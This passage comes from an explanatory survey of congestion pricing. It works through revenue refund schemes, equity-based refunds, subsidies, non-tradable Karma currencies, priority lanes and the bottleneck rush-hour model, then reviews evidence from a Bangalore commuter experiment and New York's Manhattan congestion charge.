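In the example with three users, the revenue would be $10 without the first user, $10 without the second and $20 without the third. Each user gets back a third of the revenue without them, so the refunds total $13.33 and the operator keeps $6.67 of the $20. In the ten-driver example, VCG payments raise 25 minutes with ten drivers and also with nine, so each driver gets 2.5 minutes back and the rule returns all the revenue.

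To find out how much the rule returns in general, Naroditskiy and Steinberg first consider a single road and users who can stay at home. If latency is convex, the rule never pays out more than it collects. With 20 users, it returns at least about 60 percent of the revenue when latency is proportional to traffic, and about 40 percent when it is proportional to the square of traffic. For 100 users and proportional latency, their formula gives about 80 percent. As the number of users grows, the share approaches 100 percent for any latency that rises more slowly than exponentially.

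Congestion makes this possible because, when one user is removed, the remaining users still delay each other and pay for it. If users did not slow each other down and a road had one place fewer than there were users, removing one user would leave a place for everyone else. The revenue without that user would be zero, and the rule might return nothing.

On larger networks, revenue can rise when a user leaves. Naroditskiy and Steinberg give an example in which six users pay 8 in total, but five of them would pay 12 without the sixth. The rule could then return more than it collects. Cavallo's version prevents this by basing each refund on the lowest revenue the user could bring about with any report. The original rule still returns nearly all the revenue in large networks if no single user has much effect on the best level of traffic on a link or on how steeply latency rises at that level.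 However, Naroditskiy and Steinberg leave open how large a deficit the rule might cause.

### Refunds for different income groups

Equal refunds can leave some users with much larger gains than others. Suppose again that two of the ten drivers value a minute at $3 and eight at $1, and that a $7 toll on road B minimizes the total value of travel time. The table treats the drivers as a flow and shows each driver's trip cost. The last column uses a formula Guo and Yang published in 2010.

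| Driver | No toll | Toll, no refund | Toll, equal refund | Toll, refund by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values a minute at $3 | $30 | $16 | $13.90 | $25.10 |
| Values a minute at $1 | $10 | $10 | $7.90 | $5.10 |

The formula first returns each group to its cost before the toll, then divides the total saving. The toll lowers the total value of time spent traveling from $140 to $91, which leaves $49 to share, or $4.90 per driver. The $1 drivers each receive $4.90. The $3 drivers each gained $14 from the toll, so they pay another $9.10 and keep $4.90. The same method works on any network of small users, as long as the tolls lower the total value of time spent.

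*When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula to study inequality. It starts from an earlier result, the Inequity Theorem, which assumes that everyone makes the same trip and values time in proportion to income, so without tolls everyone loses the same share of income to travel. Under these assumptions, any toll without refunds increases inequality. In the table, the toll helps only the $3 drivers. If every user instead gains the same number of dollars, as in the last column, poorer users gain a larger share of their income and inequality falls.

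The operator can also give more of the saving to the poor. Jalota and colleagues prove that among the schemes that leave no group worse off, at least one has both the lowest total cost and the lowest inequality. If the operator measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, it should use the refunds to raise the lowest incomes as far as possible.

Refunds cannot always make up for unequal trips. In one of their examples, high-income users have their own road, which takes 1/2. Low-income users choose between a road that takes x and one that always takes 1, so without tolls their trip takes 1. Even the best routing lowers their average only to 3/4. Low-income users still lose a larger share of income than high-income users, who have no reason to accept a scheme that leaves them worse off.

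Jalota and colleagues assume that the operator knows everyone's income, value of time and trip. If the operator had to ask drivers for this information, a $3 driver in the table could gain $14 by claiming to be a $1 driver. *Personalized Pareto-Improving Pricing-and-Routing Schemes for Near-Optimum Freight Routing* deals with this problem for trucks by choosing routes and payments together. Drivers have the lowest expected cost if they report honestly, none expects to be worse off than without the scheme, and the payments cancel out on average. These conditions are weaker than returning all the money in every case and making honesty best whatever others report, so the impossibility theorem does not rule them out. In simulations, the scheme led to less travel time and lower costs than tolls with equal refunds.

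### Paying drivers to take the slower road

The operator could also pay drivers 5 minutes to use road A instead of charging them 5 minutes to use B. Five drivers would again choose each road, and everyone's net cost would be 5 minutes, but the operator would have to find 25 minutes' worth of money elsewhere. A toll with its revenue refunded equally to all drivers is halfway between this payment and a toll with no refund.

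Subsidies require smaller payments per link than tolls. In *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021) limit the payment on each link to a fixed share of its latency. For linear latencies, users who all value time equally, and payments that the operator sets from each link's own latency function, they find the following prices of anarchy.

| Largest payment as a share of latency | Best toll | Best subsidy |
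|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1/4 | 1.164 | 1.125 |
| 1/2 | 1.067 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best subsidy on a link with latency ax + b is b/2, if the limit allows it. This is the demand-independent subsidy described earlier, which makes the user's cost half the marginal cost. Halving the cost of every link changes nobody's route, so a toll that at most doubles the cost of a link has the same effect as a subsidy of at most half its latency.

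Subsidies are less reliable when users differ in how they weigh money against time. In the ten-driver example, a 5-minute subsidy on A divides the traffic exactly as the fixed 5-minute toll on B does, so it is equally sensitive to these differences. Both are more sensitive than the toll that varies with traffic. In an example network from Ferguson and colleagues, half the users count money at double its value and the other half count it at half its value. Without payments, total travel time is 1.47 times the optimum. It is 1.32 times the optimum with a subsidy and 1.04 times with a toll, although either payment would produce the optimum if all users were alike.

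Very large tolls can remove this problem. Ferguson and colleagues prove that for convex latencies, no subsidy calculated only from each link's latency function can do the same, however much the operator pays.

### Currencies that money cannot buy

Commuters who make the same trip every day can take turns on the fast road. Salazar, Paccagnan and colleagues (2020), in *Urgency-aware Optimal Routing in Repeated Games through Artificial Currencies*, propose a currency called Karma that users can neither buy nor exchange. They spend it on the fast road and earn it on the slow one. To keep the total supply constant at the optimum, the price of the fast road must be

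reward on the slow road × (optimal traffic on the slow road ÷ optimal traffic on the fast road).

In the ten-driver example, the price equals the reward, so each driver can take road B every other day. The average trip takes 7.5 minutes, the same as the net cost with a toll and an equal refund. Drivers can also save road B for days when they are in a hurry.

If too many drivers take the fast road, they spend more Karma than they earn, until some don't have enough left to take it. Salazar and colleagues prove that traffic on two parallel roads converges to the optimum from any starting balances that leave drivers able to plan ahead. They assume each driver's urgency is drawn at random each day from the same distribution, drivers sometimes stay at home, and the fast road is always faster. The operator needs to know the optimal traffic but not how urgency is distributed.

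In simulations with 1,000 drivers, total travel time came within 1 percent of the optimum. The drivers' discomfort, weighted by urgency, was 14 to 20 percent lower than if the operator had assigned the same number of drivers to each road at random. When drivers started with too much Karma, the prices had no effect until the drivers had spent the excess.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes an auction version for priority lanes on a highway. Each day users bid tokens, the highest bidders get in, up to the lanes' capacity, and the operator redistributes their payments among all users at the end of the day. The scheme depends on repetition, because if the lanes were available only once, leftover tokens would be worthless and everyone would bid as if their trip were urgent.

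Elokda and colleagues prefer tokens to money because a rich driver can outbid a poor one who is in a greater hurry. They measure success by the product of users' long-run benefits, which does not require comparing one person's urgency with another's. This also means that tokens cannot give more use of the fast road to people whose time is always worth more. If the two $3 drivers and eight $1 drivers take turns, the average trip uses $22.50 worth of time for each $3 driver and $7.50 for each $1 driver. These figures are a quarter lower than the original ones, but the total is $105, compared with $91 under the $7 toll. The $105 would fall if drivers' urgency varied from day to day.

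### Optional priority fees

An operator can also make the payment voluntary. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026) model this in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, where every link has a free regular service and a paid priority service. Priority users go first, so they delay the regular users but are not delayed by them. Li and colleagues prove that if latencies are linear and the fee on each link equals the marginal-cost toll, every equilibrium has the optimal total travel time.

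On road B, suppose a driver's delay depends on their place in the line and averages x minutes when x drivers use the road. The priority fee is worth 5 minutes. If five drivers use B and all pay, each has an average delay of 5 minutes and a total cost of 10, including the fee. A driver who refused to pay would go last and take 10 minutes, the same as on road A. If only three of the five paid, the average cost on B would be 8 minutes for those who paid and those who didn't, and drivers would move there from A. So in equilibrium everyone on B pays, and drivers are no better off than with a compulsory toll.

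Drivers can be better off if there is no other road. With all ten drivers on B, the fee would be 10 minutes, and each would be indifferent between paying and not paying, no matter how many others paid. Each driver's cost would be 10 minutes if nobody paid and 20 minutes if everyone did, the same as under the compulsory toll.

The fee has to differ between links. Li and colleagues construct a network of parallel routes with one link, two links, four links and so on, where the right total fee is the same on every route. If every link has the same fee, the total is too low on the short routes or too high on the long ones. As the number of routes grows, the price of anarchy under the best such fee approaches 4/3, the worst possible ratio without any fee.

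Priority fees also cannot close a link, because the regular service is always free. In Braess's network, the middle link takes no time, so priority on it would be worthless. Unlike a compulsory toll, a priority fee there would not keep anyone off the link.

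## Charging by time of day, and what trials and city charges have shown

The tolls described so far change which road people take. Commuters can also avoid the worst traffic by leaving earlier or later. William Vickrey, whose auction rule led to VCG payments, published a model of that choice in 1969. The model has a single road with a bottleneck, such as a bridge, that lets a fixed number of cars through per hour. When cars arrive faster than that, they queue.

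### A rush hour at one bridge

Suppose 6,000 drivers all want to cross a bridge at 9:00, but only 3,000 can cross per hour. The rush lasts two hours, so most drivers have to cross early or late. Each hour in the queue costs a driver $12, each hour early costs $6 and each hour late costs $24.

*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) finds the equilibrium by starting with the first and last drivers to cross. The first has nobody ahead, and the last can leave home in time to reach the bridge as the queue clears. Neither waits, so their only cost is being early or late, and the two costs must be equal or one driver would prefer the other's time. The rush therefore starts 1.6 hours before 9:00 and ends 0.4 hours after, since 6 × 1.6 = 24 × 0.4 = 9.6. In equilibrium, each driver's cost is $9.60, for a total of $57,600.

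A driver who crosses at exactly 9:00 is neither early nor late, so the whole $9.60 comes from waiting 48 minutes in the queue. The operator can replace this queue with a toll that rises and falls as the queue does.

| Time of crossing | Cost of being early or late | Queue without a toll | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | $9.60 | none | $0 |
| 8:12 | $4.80 | 24 minutes | $4.80 |
| 9:00 | $0 | 48 minutes | $9.60 |
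| 9:12 | $4.80 | 24 minutes | $4.80 |
| 9:24 | $9.60 | none | $0 |

Without the toll, drivers join the queue at a rate of 6,000 an hour until 8:12 and 1,000 an hour after that. With the toll, they reach the bridge at a steady 3,000 an hour. They cross at the same rate as before, but nobody waits. The total cost, excluding tolls, halves to $28,800, and the operator collects $28,800 in tolls. Each driver's total cost, including the toll, stays at $9.60 until the operator returns the money. Refunding $4.80 to each driver then lowers everyone's net cost to $4.80.

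The toll also equals the VCG payment each driver would owe. If a driver who crosses at 9:00 stayed home, someone from the edge of the rush could take that place and save $9.60. Taking the place of a driver who crosses at 8:12 would save the same person only $4.80.

### When drivers differ

The toll halves the total cost only because everyone wants to cross at the same time. Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026) note in *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* that the saving can be much larger when preferred times vary. Suppose the drivers' preferred times are spread evenly over 1 hour and 54 minutes, slightly less than the two hours the bridge needs. With the toll, nobody has to cross more than 5 minutes from their preferred time, and the total cost is $1,440. Without the toll, the queue must still grow and shrink at the same rates as before, or drivers would want to change places in it. The queue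 still reaches 48 minutes and costs $28,800, so the toll removes 95 percent of the total cost.

Drivers may also differ in how much delay costs them. *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* (2020) divides them into groups and defines an equilibrium in which everyone in a group has the same cost. Suppose everyone again wants to cross at 9:00, but all three hourly costs are twice as high for half of the drivers. Without a toll, the cost per driver is $9.60 in the lower-cost group and $19.20 in the higher-cost group. Under the best toll, which reaches $14.40 at 9:00, only the higher-cost group crosses between 8:12 and 9:12. Before any refund, this toll lowers the cost for each driver in that group by $4.80, to $14.40, and leaves the cost for each of the others at $9.60.

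### Tolls with a few steps, or none

Most real tolls change a few times a day at most. Jalota and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Laih that the best toll with m steps removes m/(m + 1) of the queueing that a continuously changing toll would remove. In the first bridge example, a one-step toll would lower the total cost from $57,600 to $43,200, and a three-step toll would lower it to $36,000. The actual saving depends on what drivers do near a step, for example whether they stop short of the bridge to wait for a lower price.

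A toll that is the same all day gives nobody a reason to travel at a different time, so it can reduce congestion only by persuading some people not to drive. Suppose the 6,000 commuters can also take a train, at a cost of $8 per trip.

| Toll | Drivers | Train passengers | Total cost without tolls paid | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 1,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| Flat, $4 | 2,500 | 3,500 | $38,000 | $10,000 |
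| Changing, up to $8 | 5,000 | 1,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |

Each of these tolls is the best of its kind. The flat toll saves half as much as the changing one, and does so by moving half of the drivers to the train. Each commuter's cost, including any toll, is $8 in all three cases, so the saving equals the revenue, and the toll that raises the most money also lowers the total cost the most.

Jalota and colleagues prove that, in their version of the model, the flat toll with the highest revenue raises at least half as much as the best toll that varies over time. If public transport is not much less attractive than driving, the total cost is also at most twice the minimum. In numerical tests with realistic values, flat tolls raised 80 to 90 percent of the highest possible revenue, and the total cost was at most 8 to 25 percent above the minimum.

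### Tolls that change over time on a whole network

A city has many bottlenecks, and a delay at one changes when drivers reach the next. Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026), in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, studied which traffic patterns an operator can support by giving each link its own toll that varies over time. A traffic pattern specifies how much traffic enters each link at each moment. In their model, drivers choose their routes but not their departure times, and everyone who enters a link at the same moment pays the same toll.

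If all drivers have the same destination and value time equally, the operator can calculate the tolls directly. The toll on a link from v to w is

longest time from v − time on the link − longest time from w,

where "longest time" is the time the slowest route to the destination would take. The operator works this out for each moment, using the time at which a driver would reach w. In the ten-driver example with five drivers on each road, the toll on road B is 10 − 5 − 0 = 5 minutes, and the toll on A is zero. These tolls make every route in use cost as much as the slowest one, so drivers have no reason to change routes. They can support a bad traffic pattern just as easily as a good one.

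This method fails if drivers value time differently. Graf and colleagues give an example with two roads, to which we add numbers. One road takes 1 minute, the other takes 2, and the operator wants half of the traffic on each. Some drivers value a minute at $2 and the rest at $1. As long as more than half of the arriving drivers are $2 drivers, some of them have to take the slower road. They would all choose the faster road if its toll were below $2, and the slower one if it were above $2, so the toll must be exactly $2. Once they make up less than half of the traffic, some $1 drivers have to take the faster road, so the right toll jumps from $2 to $1.

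The operator also has to get the right drivers onto each road, because if both types used both roads, the toll would have to be $2 and $1 at the same time. Graf and colleagues find the tolls and the assignment together by extending the linear program described earlier for users with different values of time. Each link now has a separate traffic limit for each moment, and the toll is the price of that limit.

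There are infinitely many of these limits, so it is not obvious that suitable prices exist. Graf and colleagues prove that they do if everyone has the same destination, traffic lasts for a finite time, and drivers care only about travel time and tolls. If every link also takes some time to cross, the operator can support any pattern in which traffic stays at the destination once it arrives. With several destinations, they must assume that the prices exist to characterize the patterns that tolls support.

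These theorems do not identify the best pattern. Graf and colleagues cite work by Frascaria and Olver that finds this pattern, and tolls that support it, for identical drivers who share an origin and destination and choose when to leave. They also cite a study of constant tolls, in which traffic can have several equilibria with different costs and may not settle in finite time.

### Peak charges for commuters in Bangalore

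The bottleneck model assumes that drivers readily change their departure times to save money. Kreindler (2024), in *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, tested this with 497 commuters in Bangalore. They were recruited at gas stations, and their phones recorded their trips. Some faced a charge per kilometer in both the morning and the evening. It rose for an hour, stayed at its peak of 12 or 24 rupees for an hour, then fell for an hour. The charges lasted three weeks and came out of a prepaid account. To discourage people from leaving their phones at home, Kreindler also charged them on weekdays when they made no trips.

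Commuters who usually traveled before the morning peak left 3 to 4 minutes earlier on average. Kreindler measured the overall response by calculating what each group's trips would have cost under the same schedule of charges. This amount fell by 13 percent in the higher-rate group. The fall in the lower-rate group was smaller and not statistically significant. Sending commuters information about their trips without charging them had no detectable effect.

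A second test charged commuters 80 or 160 rupees for driving through a small circular area on their usual route. They could avoid the charge by taking a detour that was 3 to 14 minutes longer. 254 of the commuters were eligible. Use of a detour rose by 27 percentage points, and some of the increase lasted after the charge ended. This suggests that commuters were initially reluctant to change routes partly because of habit or the effort of switching, which the route-choice models in earlier sections leave out.

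From these responses, Kreindler estimated that an hour of travel cost commuters 595 rupees (about $9), an hour of being early cost 534 and an hour of being late cost 346. By these estimates, being early is almost as unpleasant as driving, whereas in the bridge example it costs half as much as queueing. The estimates are imprecise, and the data cannot rule out much higher costs of being early or late.

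An experiment with 497 people is too small to change traffic in a large city, so Kreindler estimated the effect of charging everyone. He combined the commuters' preferences with data from about 140,000 trips on how traffic affects speed. Travel time per kilometer rose linearly with the number of vehicles on the road, even at the busiest times. An extra 7-kilometer trip at 9 a.m. took 26 minutes and added about 15 minutes to total driving time in the city. At 7 a.m., the same trip would add only about 1 minute.

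In the simulation, the best charges lowered the average trip time from 37.5 to 35 minutes, but the inconvenience of traveling at less convenient times offset about two thirds of this gain. The net gain was 2.3 percent of the cost of a trip, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.3 to 9.1 percent. It was 5.7 percent of the costs above those on empty roads, compared with 50 percent in the standard bottleneck model. Commuters were willing to move their trips by only a few minutes, which barely changes how much a trip delays others.

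The charges in the experiment were closer to marginal-cost tolls than most city charges are. They rose and fell gradually and depended on distance. The higher peak rate was close to the simulation's best peak rate of about 25 rupees per kilometer. However, Kreindler based the hours on each commuter's habits rather than on the delay caused at each moment.

The gain may not be this small in other cities. If travel time rose with the number of vehicles raised to the power 1.5, the gain would be 11.6 percent. The simulation also omits pollution and the time saved by bus passengers, which Kreindler roughly estimates would be worth more than the drivers' own gain. But it assumes that collecting the charges is free and that drivers get all the money back. Even then, people who usually travel at the peak lose on balance, because they pay the highest charges.

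### Faster traffic in and around Manhattan

In January 2025, New York began charging vehicles that enter Manhattan south of 60th Street, except on the highways along the two rivers. Cars pay $9 once a day if they enter between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends, and $2.25 at other times. A marginal-cost toll would depend on the streets a car uses and how busy they are. New York's charge has only two levels, and a car that drives around the zone all day pays the same as one that parks after a block.

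In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used Google Maps data to estimate what traffic speeds in New York would have been without the charge. They based the estimate on speeds in other large American cities, weighted so that together they matched New York before the charge began. By this estimate, the charge raised average speeds in the zone by 11 percent. The gain was 15 percent in the first four months and 10 percent after that. Cook and colleagues think it may have shrunk because some drivers returned when they noticed that traffic was moving faster.

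Traffic outside the zone also sped up. Speeds rose by 6.4 percent on roads where at least 80 percent of drivers were going to, from or through the zone, and by 1 to 1.5 percent on highways and main roads where fewer than 20 percent were. Cook and colleagues found little sign that drivers had moved to uncharged roads and slowed traffic there. A driver who gives up a trip to Manhattan also frees space on the roads leading there.

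The main beneficiaries are people who do not pay the charge. *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, an earlier draft by Cook and colleagues with data up to June 2025, compares private car trips that incur the charge with those that do not.

| Private car trips per day | Trips that incur the charge | Other trips in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
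| Total time saved | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
| Average time saved | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Average charge | $7.90 | none |
| Net gain if an hour is worth $40 | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

For drivers who pay New York's charge, the time saved is worth the money only if they value an hour at $169 or more. Drivers as a whole come out ahead if they value an hour at $21 or more, even if none of the revenue is returned to them. The theorem that no toll on parallel roads can make drivers better off on average before refunds applies when everyone makes the same trip. In New York, most of the time saved goes to people making other trips, who don't pay the charge.

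### Counts and speeds that seem to disagree

Other measures of speed are less favorable. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that the city's measure based on yellow taxis fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its public records, while state figures showed speeds in the zone rising by 4 percent in 2025. These figures compare traffic before and after the charge, so they also reflect anything else that affected traffic over that time. The estimate from Google Maps data is meant to remove those other effects, but it depends on how well the comparison cities show what New York's traffic would have been without the charge.

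Vehicle entries to the zone have continued to fall. From March to mid-September 2026, weekday entries were 3.4 percent lower than in the same period of 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, but those by taxis and ride-hail cars, which make up more than a third of the total, rose by 2 percent. Entries alone do not show how congested the streets are, because vehicles differ in how far they drive inside the zone.

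The different trends fit a criticism by Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), who argue that the charge affects private drivers much more than passengers of taxis and ride-hail cars. Passengers pay 75 cents per taxi trip and $1.50 per ride-hail trip. A ride-hail car that makes six trips in the zone brings in as much revenue as a private car, but each passenger weighs only $1.50 when deciding whether to travel. Ostrovsky and Yang point out that private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone, so a charge aimed mainly at them can have only a limited effect on congestion.

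Traffic fell more sharply near the edge of the zone. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* compares about 1.6 million ambulance calls on either side of 60th Street before and after the charge began. Passenger vehicle traffic near the boundary fell by about 21 percent, and ambulances' total travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 percent. This method separates the charge's effect from citywide changes well, but measures it only near the boundary.

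A toll that covered all the harm a driver causes would also include pollution, but studies disagree on whether New York's charge has reduced it. Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) reports that fine particle pollution in the zone was about 13 percent lower than weather and regional trends would predict, based on 15 monitoring sites across the city. Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect. Warren's *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds* (2026) reports that the city's health department also concluded that the charge had made no difference to air quality.

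### Few signs that drivers changed their hours

The weekday charge rises from $2.25 to $9 at 5 a.m., so drivers can save $6.75 by arriving just before then. *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing* (Pandit, 2025) uses phone data to look for changes in when people visited about 24,700 businesses in the zone, with businesses elsewhere for comparison. Visits before 5 a.m. on weekdays rose by about 5.75 percent relative to later ones. Pandit found no significant shift when the charge falls at 9 p.m. on weekdays, or at either change on weekends.

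The evidence for the 5 a.m. shift is weak. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 11 percent, and with four such tests there is almost a one-in-five chance that at least one would look significant even if nobody had changed their hours. The intervals for the two weekend changes include a shift of 5.75 percent, so drivers may still have responded to them. The data also include visits by people who came on foot or by subway.

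We would learn little about the gradual toll in the bottleneck model even from a precise estimate of the Manhattan charge's effects. The charge stays at $9 for 16 hours on weekdays, so someone who arrives at 10 a.m. instead of 9 pays the same amount. Most of its effect on daytime traffic must come from people who give up the trip or travel another way.

### Whether $9 is the right price

The studies of Manhattan compare one set of prices to having no charge. They show that the charge made traffic faster, but not whether a higher, lower or more varied charge would do better.

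In theory, the best zone charge can differ from the delay a trip causes inside the zone, because the charge also affects traffic on free roads and in free hours. Tarduno (2022), in *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, shows that if a charge pushes traffic onto those roads or into those hours, the best price is lower than the harm a charged trip causes. In New York, roads outside the zone became faster, which is a reason to charge more. According to Pandit, one study of London found less traffic on free roads leading into the zone, while a study of Milan found more on free roads outside it.

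The potential gain also depends on how sharply speeds respond to traffic. Cook and colleagues attribute New York's large gains to roads where removing a few cars raises speeds a lot, whereas Kreindler found a steady relationship between traffic and speed in Bangalore. But Cook and colleagues note in an earlier draft that average speeds in the zone are below 15 miles per hour even at 3 a.m., which limits what any charge could achieve.

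Jalota and colleagues compared flat and changing tolls in a model. With parameters consistent with New York's actual toll, a flat toll set to maximize revenue raised about 97 percent of the highest possible revenue, and the total cost was less than 1 percent above the minimum. One reason is that many people in New York use public transport. But the model treats the whole zone as a single system, so it does not show how much the city could gain by charging more on the busiest streets or for longer drives.

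Evidence from several price levels would help. Pandit cites a study of Singapore, where charges are higher at peak times, which found that a 10 percent increase in the charge reduces traffic by 2 to 3 percent. Manhattan's charge is due to rise to $12 in 2028, which will give researchers a second daytime price to study there.
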